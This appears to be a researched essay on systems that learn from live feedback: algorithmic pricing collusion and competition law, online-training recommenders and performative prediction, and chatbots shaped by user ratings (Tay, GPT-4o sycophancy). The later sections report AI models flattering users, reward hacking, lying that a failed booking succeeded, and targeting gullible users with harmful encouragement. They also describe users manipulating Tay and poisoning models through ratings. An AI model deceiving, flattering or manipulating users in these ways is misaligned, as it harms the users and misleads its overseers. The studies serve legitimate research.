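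The working paper also found that once both stations in a pair had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes resemble the punishments that Calvano and colleagues saw in simulation, and they came at about the same time as the rise in margins.

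Margins did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. If the software had already been able to keep prices high when it was installed, one might expect margins to have risen within weeks.

### Was the software learning?

According to Clark and Ershov, the vendors say in their promotional material that the software trains on past prices, costs and sales, then keeps learning in use by setting prices and feeding the resulting sales back in. The vendors also say that a large majority of customers let it run without human intervention. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) interprets the gradual rise in margins as a sign that the algorithms took time to learn.

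However, the timing rules out the simplest kind of learning. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes a year. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed far more than that. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* mentions a faster set-up, but even that needed about 50,000 periods, which would take this station nearly 14 years. Software that learnt to avoid price wars in one year may instead have used a more efficient algorithm, trained in advance or combined the experience of many stations.

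The delay could also have nothing to do with the algorithm. Perhaps a vendor released a better version in 2018, or managers overrode the software at first and later came to trust it. Assad and colleagues could not observe the programs, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands they mention.

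### Learning, fast reactions and shared data

Pricing software can raise prices by learning independently, by following fixed rules that react quickly to competitors, or by pooling data from several competitors that use the same vendor. The law treats these methods differently, although people often call all of them algorithmic collusion.

Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, analyse the fast reactions. Suppose one shop reviews its prices every Monday and its competitor runs a program that matches any cut within minutes. The program needs only a line or two of code and does no learning. The first shop leaves its price alone because it would gain almost no customers by cutting it. The competitor would match the cut before anyone noticed the difference.

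Online retail shows how such rules can first lower prices and then raise them. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, which uses data from an e-commerce market, finds that sellers who started using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. The companies that make the tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. When two sellers' programs have undercut each other a cent at a time until almost no profit is left, one program can jump back to a high price, and the other, still following its rule to stay a cent below, rises with it. The study finds that these strategies do raise prices. The programs did not learn them from the price wars; the vendors saw what was happening and rewrote the rules.

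The best-known example of a shared vendor is RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Landlords supplied private data, such as their vacancy rates, and the software used competitors' data to recommend rents to each landlord. Because a program like this also recommends rents to a landlord's competitors, it doesn't have to learn by trial and error how they will react. It can, in principle, choose the rents that are best for the landlords as a group.

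*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) reports that Calder-Wang and Kim found this effect in rental housing, where a common algorithm took competitors' profits into account. The paper finds something similar for large batteries that sell electricity. Bids from the same provider moved together more closely than bids from different providers, and the gap widened after a reform in July 2025 gave the market more information. The paper also tests whether each battery bid as it would have if the provider had cared only about that battery's owner. It found signs that bids took other owners' profits into account only where concentration exceeded 30%. Switching a single battery to the bid that was best for its owner alone would have moved the regional price noticeably, by $1.28 per megawatt-hour in the median case and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases.

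All three explanations fit at least some of the German evidence. A fixed matching rule would produce the immediate responses to price cuts. Two neighbouring stations might also have used the same vendor, though Clark and Ershov say nobody could observe this directly. Learning most easily explains the year's delay, but a vendor could also have caused it by rewriting its rules, as the e-commerce vendors did. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software stations use, which would at least show how often neighbours share a vendor.

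### A law that looks for agreements

Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it does not forbid them to set high prices independently, even if each expects the others to do the same. Courts therefore look for communication, such as a meeting or a message, which two programs that learn separately do not produce. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that decides on its own to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. The law is similarly hard to apply to fixed rules that react to public prices.

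A shared vendor is an easier legal target because contracts and data connect it to its customers. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub. In the European Union's Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a booking system used by multiple travel agencies capped discounts at 3% and notified the agencies through the system. Marty and Warin (2025), in a brief to Canada's Competition Bureau, explain that the European Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the cap and did not object could be liable, even if they had not spoken to each other.

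The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and later settled. *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026) describes the terms. When RealPage recommends rents from current data, it may use only public information and the landlord's own records. Private data from other landlords must be at least a year old, and RealPage may not use it to model local markets. The settlement also limits how often the software may suggest increases. It binds only RealPage and the government, so it sets no precedent for other vendors.

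American courts rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels colluded through a common pricing tool, Rainmaker, which according to Gardner and Londoño relied on public market data. But an appeals court recently revived a similar claim, involving non-public data, about hotels in Atlantic City.

Some states have gone further. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, bans the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices, and it makes lawsuits harder to dismiss early. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bans landlords from using software that coordinates rents between them. RealPage sued to block the law on free-speech grounds shortly before it took effect. Both laws target shared software, and neither clearly covers competitors whose separate programs learn to avoid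 price cuts.

European guidance has a similar gap. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors hold companies responsible for the algorithms they use and warn against exchanging sensitive data through a shared tool. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, said in 2018 that it needed more evidence before recommending changes. It suggested that, with such evidence, companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and the law might cover outside software suppliers. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that further evidence of algorithms coordinating by themselves might require a new legal approach. The UK has since given its competition authority power to set conduct rules for the most powerful digital companies, but this power does not cover a typical petrol station or landlord.

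### Who gains from faster prices

Pricing that follows demand closely has benefits. A hotel that cuts its rates on a quiet night fills rooms that would have stood empty, and higher taxi fares at busy times bring out more drivers. Landlords whose software notices a downturn early may lower rents sooner. Gardner and Londoño, who write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, add that small companies can buy pricing software they could never afford to develop. That could help them compete with larger companies.

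Customers may not share in these gains. Marty and Warin describe the extreme case of a monopolist that can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. It sells to everyone who values the product above its cost, but nearly all the benefit goes to the seller. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, finds a less extreme result when companies buy pricing software from an outside developer. In his model, prices follow demand more closely and the industry's profit rises, but consumers are worse off.

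The German stations that gained most clearly from pricing software were in small markets where every competitor adopted it, and they gained at their customers' expense. Such markets may not be common, since only about a fifth of stations adopted the software. Normann and colleagues argue more generally that research may overstate the risk of collusion if it ignores how people decide whether to adopt an algorithm.

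### The dispute over new rules

Those who want new rules point to a gap in existing law. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article that MacKay co-wrote, argues that antitrust is too narrow because fast algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level without collusion. Marty and Warin list several possible remedies. Authorities could presume coordination in a concentrated market with unexplained high prices, and require companies to show that their algorithms work independently. They could also require companies to add some randomness to their algorithms, or stop competitors from using the same algorithm provider.

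Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing programs in simulated markets before release and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This seems more promising than reading the code, since a learning program's strategy may not appear there. But a program that passes against the regulator's simulated competitor could still learn to keep prices high against a real one, as Calvano and colleagues' rematching test suggests.

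Gardner and Londoño argue that new rules are unnecessary because watching competitors' prices is a normal part of competition, which software makes cheaper. Existing law restricted RealPage, which used private data, but not the Las Vegas hotels, which did not. They also point out that collusion in simulations depends on a small number of sellers and weakens when new ones can enter. They would therefore rather remove barriers to entry, such as the zoning rules that limit house building. A ban on fast or common software might stop practices that lower prices.

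Their objection to the simulations is weaker against the German study, which used prices from real stations in a market that new competitors could, in principle, enter. The legal cases they cite all involve shared vendors, so those cases don't show that existing law can deal with independent learning. Their warning about side effects is stronger, because some rules would clearly restrict useful pricing. Marty and Warin share this concern, although they favour more oversight.

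Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The rule is not aimed at algorithms. DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), which summarises research by the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics and the research institute ZEW, compares about 15,000 stations over the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by about six cents per litre, with the largest increases at small chains and independent stations. Prices now spike once a day at a predictable time instead of seven or eight times, so drivers can more easily tell when to fill up, but they pay more from midday until the early evening. The comparison covers a short period during the Iran conflict, when wholesale prices were volatile and petrol prices lagged behind them, so some of the increase may have other causes.

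## Recommendation and advertising systems that retrain on live clicks

Companies have published details of how their recommendation and advertising systems learn in use, whereas outsiders can only guess how much of the pricing software at German petrol stations did so. Recommendation and advertising systems were learning from live traffic years before anyone released a large language model.

Search advertising gave companies a strong reason to build systems that retrain on live clicks. A search engine earns money from an ad only if someone clicks it, so it needs to estimate accurately how likely a click is for each ad and query. In a conference talk, Google (2013) described an online learning algorithm for this task that had billions of adjustable numbers and made billions of predictions a day on live traffic. Facebook had more than 750 million daily users and a million advertisers when its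 engineers published *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). They found that combining two standard methods, decision trees and logistic regression, predicted clicks over 3% better than either alone. Fresher training data also helped, but only slightly, and much less than choosing the right model and inputs.

### From a click to new weights

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, sells to other businesses through BytePlus Recommend. Its models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and item. The rest of the network, which all users share, combines the embeddings to make predictions, such as the chance of a click. Training adjusts both parts, so the embeddings are also weights. They take up most of the model, which can reach several terabytes. Monolith adds embeddings for new users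 and items once they have appeared more than a few times, and deletes the embeddings of users and items that have been inactive for long enough.

Suppose an app shows a woman a video at 8:00 and she likes it at 8:01. At 8:00 the system records the model's inputs, such as her identity and the video's. At 8:01 it receives a separate record of the like. Both records carry the same request key, which a program called the joiner uses to combine them into one training example. Some responses take days, such as when a customer buys something she saw last week. The unmatched records don't all fit in memory, so the joiner moves older ones to disk and searches there when it finds no match in memory.

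People ignore far more items than they click, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored ones. This makes clicks more common in the training data than in real use. If the true rate is 1 click for every 99 non-clicks, and the system keeps one non-click in ten, the model trains on 1 click for every 9.9 non-clicks and learns a click rate of about 9%. The sampling rate is known, so the software can correct the prediction to 1% before using it.

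The joined examples go to a training copy of the model, which updates its weights with each small batch. A separate serving copy makes the recommendations. Every minute, Monolith sends the serving copy only the embeddings that have changed, a small fraction of the total, because sending the whole model that often would overload the network. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes. The shared weights change more slowly, so Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

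The serving copy therefore combines embeddings that are a minute or so old with shared weights that may be a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss of quality from this. But a new combination goes live every minute, which is too often for people to review each one.

Monolith also saves a checkpoint of the training copy once a day, in case a machine fails. Liu and colleagues had expected to need more frequent checkpoints. In their example, a model is spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one machine fails every ten days, and each failure loses a day of feedback from 15,000 of the service's 15 million users.

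### The value of faster updates

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of update speed using a public data set with seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and replayed the last two in slices. The model predicted the clicks in each slice before training on it, so larger slices meant longer delays between updates. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen ignored one, which is 50% for random guessing.

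| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gave about two thirds of the gain from updating every 30 minutes. Shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but on this data set the gains from shortening it diminished quickly.

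The figures were much larger in a seven-day live test, in which online training improved the AUC of one of ByteDance's ad models by 14% to 18% compared with batch training. The paper does not explain how these percentages were calculated or how often the batch-trained model received new data, so the test is better evidence that online training helps than of how much it helps.

Updates within minutes are now common. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for the streaming service Yandex Music that receives new weights every 10 minutes. When a listener skips a song, the skip takes a median of 45 minutes to affect the model in service. This includes a deliberate wait of at least 15 minutes to collect the listening session and match it with the system's own records. Filters then remove suspected bots and fraud, the kind of outside protection that the click-rate example needed.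 They also remove sessions from experimental models to keep those models' choices out of the training data. A live test comparing the new design with the old one found a 4.5% increase in active users, but it does not show how much the fast updates contributed.

Fast updates matter most for new items. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early ranking stage of Instagram Reels, which has to score roughly a thousand videos within a fraction of a second. To save time, the system stores the videos' embeddings in advance. In the old system, only 10–20% of videos less than 15 minutes old had a stored embedding, and the rest got a fixed low score. The new system sends updated embeddings to the serving copy in about 20 seconds instead of about five minutes, and if a video has no stored embedding, it can use the author's identity to score it. Views of videos less than five minutes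 old more than doubled. Na and colleagues also made the store 50% larger, so faster updates explain only part of the gain.

*TAGR* (2026) describes a system that chooses live-stream advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. One network proposes ads, and a second estimates their engagement and commercial value. These estimates guide the first network's training. Both networks keep learning from the same stream of user responses, so the network that scores the ads changes along with the one that proposes them.

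*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes a faster design that moves training onto the machines that serve users. In tests with production-scale data, this cut the update delay from more than 20 minutes to less than a second.

### How predictions change the data

A recommender learns mainly from responses to the items it selects, and those selections can also change what people like. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe such feedback loops mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

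In ordinary machine learning, examples come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use, so it becomes D(θ), where θ again stands for the weights. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on an example Z, its performative risk is the average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining does not minimise this directly. It collects data under the current model, θₜ, and then finds the weights that fit those data best:

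θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a video app. Suppose the app shows sports and cooking videos equally often. Without the app's influence, users click 60% of the sports videos and 40% of the cooking videos. The model predicts a click rate of 50% + θ for sports and 50% − θ for cooking. The app displays videos with higher predictions more prominently, which raises the actual click rate for sports to 60% + 0.3θ and lowers the rate for cooking to 40% − 0.3θ.

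If the model starts by predicting 50% for both, the observed rate for sports is 60%. After retraining, the model predicts 60%, but the extra prominence raises the actual rate to 63%. The next model predicts 63%, and the observed rate is 63.9%. The predictions settle at 64.3%, where they match the actual rate, so further retraining changes nothing. In the formula for the stable point, θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.143.

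The optimal model has θ = 0.1/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.25, so it predicts a 75% click rate for sports, while the actual rate is 67.5%. Its estimate of the click rate is worse than the stable model's, but its average squared error is lower (0.225 compared with 0.230) because the exaggerated prediction moves users' click rate further from 50%, where clicks are hardest to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error.

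Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. With a further condition on the loss, stable and optimal models are close to each other. Without such conditions, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and that in some cases retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

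Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose an app promotes a video only if its predicted click rate is at least 50%, but promotion annoys people and cuts the rate from 60% to 40%. When the model predicts 60%, the app promotes the video and the rate falls to 40%. After retraining, the model predicts 40%, so the app stops promoting the video, the rate returns to 60%, and the cycle repeats. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt changes are common in practice, because many decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

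The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. This is doubtful for recommendation feeds, because a person who has watched cooking videos for a year may respond differently from one who has just joined.

### Raising the score by changing the users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose score is its accuracy in predicting clicks. It can raise the score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. It might strengthen their existing interests or drive away people whose tastes are hard to guess. The same problem can arise in any system trained on human feedback, including chatbots trained on user approval.

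Ordinary training usually doesn't exploit this opportunity because each update fits the model only to data already collected, without accounting for how the new model will affect later data. When a learner behaves as if the incentive to influence later data did not exist, Krueger and colleagues call that incentive hidden. They tested whether changing the training method could reveal it, even if the measure of success stayed the same.

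In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a model has to predict two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learnt the trick, because models that used it made their later predictions easier, scored well and had their weights copied.

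Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing a topic increases a user's interest in it, and people use the service less when the top story does not appeal to them. Users would therefore change under any recommender. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, users' interests shifted further, and the mix of users changed sooner. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They tried moving the models between separate copies of the simulation, so that no model would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

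The simulated users were designed to be easy to influence, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much real feeds change people. But they show that the choice of training method can matter even if the target stays the same. Companies that test several versions of a recommender for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement are also selecting on delayed effects, though among far fewer versions. A gain in engagement would count as a success in such a test even if it came from changing users' tastes.

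### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can show whether a different ranking changes people's views, but not whether a recommender has learnt to change them. During the 2020 US election, researchers ran large randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) summarises their finding that feed ranking and resharing strongly affected which political content people saw and engaged with. The effects on opinions were much weaker. In one of the experiments, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly.

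Studies that target particular kinds of political content have found more of an effect. One used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. Hostility towards the other party rose when people saw more of these posts and fell when they saw fewer.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own among 9,386 adults recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the rankings were meant to reduce polarization, for example by using content that challenges political stereotypes, and the fifth added news. The study tracked participants' behaviour on the platforms and surveyed them several times. It reports that the alternatives reduced polarization without sacrificing engagement. If this result holds, a company could make a feed less divisive without losing the clicks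 it trains on.

These results are compatible with the weak effect of the time-ordered feed, which removed engagement ranking but not hostile posts. Three months is also short compared with the years many people had spent on ranked feeds. An experiment that changes the feeds of a small share of users barely changes the incentives of publishers and politicians, so it cannot measure how they would adapt if everyone's feed changed.

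## Chatbots changed by user feedback: Tay and GPT-4o

Chatbot companies, like recommendation feeds, can learn from users' replies, ratings and return visits. Two well-known chatbots went wrong after taking in what users gave them. Microsoft's Tay posted racist messages within hours of its launch on Twitter in March 2016. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Tay responded to the public as it ran, which left Microsoft no time to check what it picked up, whereas OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update in advance, tested it and released it with fixed weights.

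### What Tay learned

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on 23 March 2016. It chatted with anyone who wrote to its Twitter account. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft deleted some of them, then took the account offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. By 25 March the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The following week Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test, then shut it down again after it got stuck posting the same sentence several times a second.

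According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a group of users who had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". The company had prepared for some trouble by giving Tay safe, canned answers about certain subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, but this method protects only against problems that someone has anticipated.

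Many of Tay's worst tweets simply repeated what users had written. If a user wrote "repeat after me" and then a sentence, Tay posted the sentence. This required no lasting learning, because the words were already in the message Tay was answering. Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft built in this command or Tay learned it from users.

Other tweets were not copies, such as Tay's reply that the Holocaust was made up when somebody asked whether it had happened. Even that reply doesn't prove that Tay had learnt from its users. It could have come from text that Microsoft used before the launch, earlier messages in the same exchange, a store of phrases collected from other users, or weights that changed during the day. Only stored phrases or changed weights would have carried one user's influence into conversations with other users.

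The popular story that Twitter users taught the chatbot Tay to be racist in a day is plausible but unconfirmed, because Microsoft released few technical details. One test would have been to ask Tay the same question from new accounts in the morning and in the evening, and see whether the answers had changed.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the GPT-4o update

Much more is known about GPT-4o, because OpenAI published two accounts of how the model became sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training.

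OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each, engineers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets, and OpenAI has not published the weights.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

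The update did well in most of the tests before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, in which some live users got the new model and others got the old one. OpenAI had tried several candidate versions, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

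OpenAI acknowledges that some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI released HH because users in the live test liked it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

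OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's context, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

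Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the late March version that the company had just restored. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. The reporting also cannot show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to any of them.

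OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the ratings in an ordinary training run, not while the model talked to users, so it had time to examine the result before release. The time didn't help, because the company neither tested for flattery nor acted on its testers' doubts.

### Why approval and benefit differ

Users usually rate an answer within seconds, before they know whether the advice was good. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for optimising language models for users' well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement.

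Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should put her savings into the soggy cereal café. The chatbot could tell her honestly that she will probably lose the money, or it could flatter her by praising her originality. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward, which stands for the developer's judgment of quality, but she is more likely to give the flattering answer a thumbs-up. The scores below are invented.

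| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs-up reward | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Total if thumbs count for 20% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Total if thumbs count for 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The two answers and the woman's opinion of them are the same in the last two rows. The flattering answer wins in the last row only because the developer gave her opinion more weight. If she follows the advice and the café fails a year later, the feedback buttons won't record that failure.

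Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard formula for an idealised training run:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(βr(y))

Here π₀(y) is the original model's chance of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled so that the chances add up to 100%.

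Suppose the original model flatters the woman 20% of the time, and β is 20. If thumbs count for 20% of the reward, training cuts the chance of flattery to 1%. If they count for 50%, training raises it from 20% to about 40%, even though the flattering answer's reward is only 0.05 higher. With thumbs still at 50% and β at 40, the chance rises to 65%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that when training optimizes only weakly for reward, a model agrees with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Stronger optimization gives more influence to a few answers with very high rewards, so the averages are no longer enough to predict whether agreement will rise or fall. The effect nearly vanishes if the original model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward,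 just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level.

People seem to have a fairly weak preference for AI answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between AI answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gaps in the other two datasets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Preferring agreement is also often reasonable, since users are often right.

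But the averages combine very different results. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' automated grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for less agreement. It is therefore too broad to say that people like flattery, and a developer can reduce the problem by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them. These were comparisons between pairs of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

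### Models that learned which users to manipulate

HH flattered so many people that the problem was obvious within a weekend. A model that behaved badly with only a few users would be harder to catch. Five months before the OpenAI incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained such models using simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

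The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. In most of the experiments, another copy of the model simulated the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on both, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

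Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Simulated users gave it low ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted it to.

Realistically, not everyone would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Most rated good advice highly. The rest, whom the researchers called gameable, rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and their profiles, which the model saw, suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

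The targeting did not depend on the profile. In a follow-up experiment, both groups started with identical information, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Because the model had less information, its targeting was less accurate, and more of the harm fell on people who would not have rewarded the behavior.

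The obvious remedies worked badly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of making a booking, which would be harder to notice. When 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

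No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the rules for how the gameable users gave ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They present the experiments as proof that the behaviour can arise and do not estimate how often it would. They also found harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested parts of this by giving 14 existing models a profile of the user directly before a question. Inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, rose by almost 7 percentage points on average. So personal information affects how much models agree with a user, even without training on that user's ratings. But the study did not train models on ratings or test whether they single out vulnerable people.

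A small group of users could also try to corrupt a model, as Tay's users did. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to make a model spread false information. The attackers need no special access. They only rate the model's answers, and the model picks up the false information when it is next trained on those ratings.

### The case for using ratings

Paid raters follow researchers' guidelines and judge conversations in which they have no stake. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that raters' judgments can therefore miss what ordinary users care about. They instead tested feedback from real users of Meta's chatbot, who could react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction.

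Only about one message in a thousand received a Love reaction. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its score as a reward alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of Llama 3, trained with a Love reward weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, in a live test covering at least a million prompts for each version. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

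The replies also became more bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell, with helpfulness falling further at the higher weight. Pushed too far, the training produced a model that kept ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" This is an example of reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. The result is evidence from real users for Williams and colleagues' general concern, though in a much milder form. Han and colleagues did not look for targeting.

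They chose the heart partly because it was associated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That suggests hearts measure more than a passing mood, but it does not show that users were better off, since HH also did well on return visits.

Ratings cost little to collect and come from people who know whether an answer solved their problem. OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' public complaints also exposed the problem with HH after it had passed the company's formal tests. Ignoring users altogether would cause other errors, because a model ought to change its answer when someone points out a real mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that crude attempts to suppress users'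 influence can make a model less reliable.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if live tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, take its own testers' impressions more seriously and announce even subtle updates.

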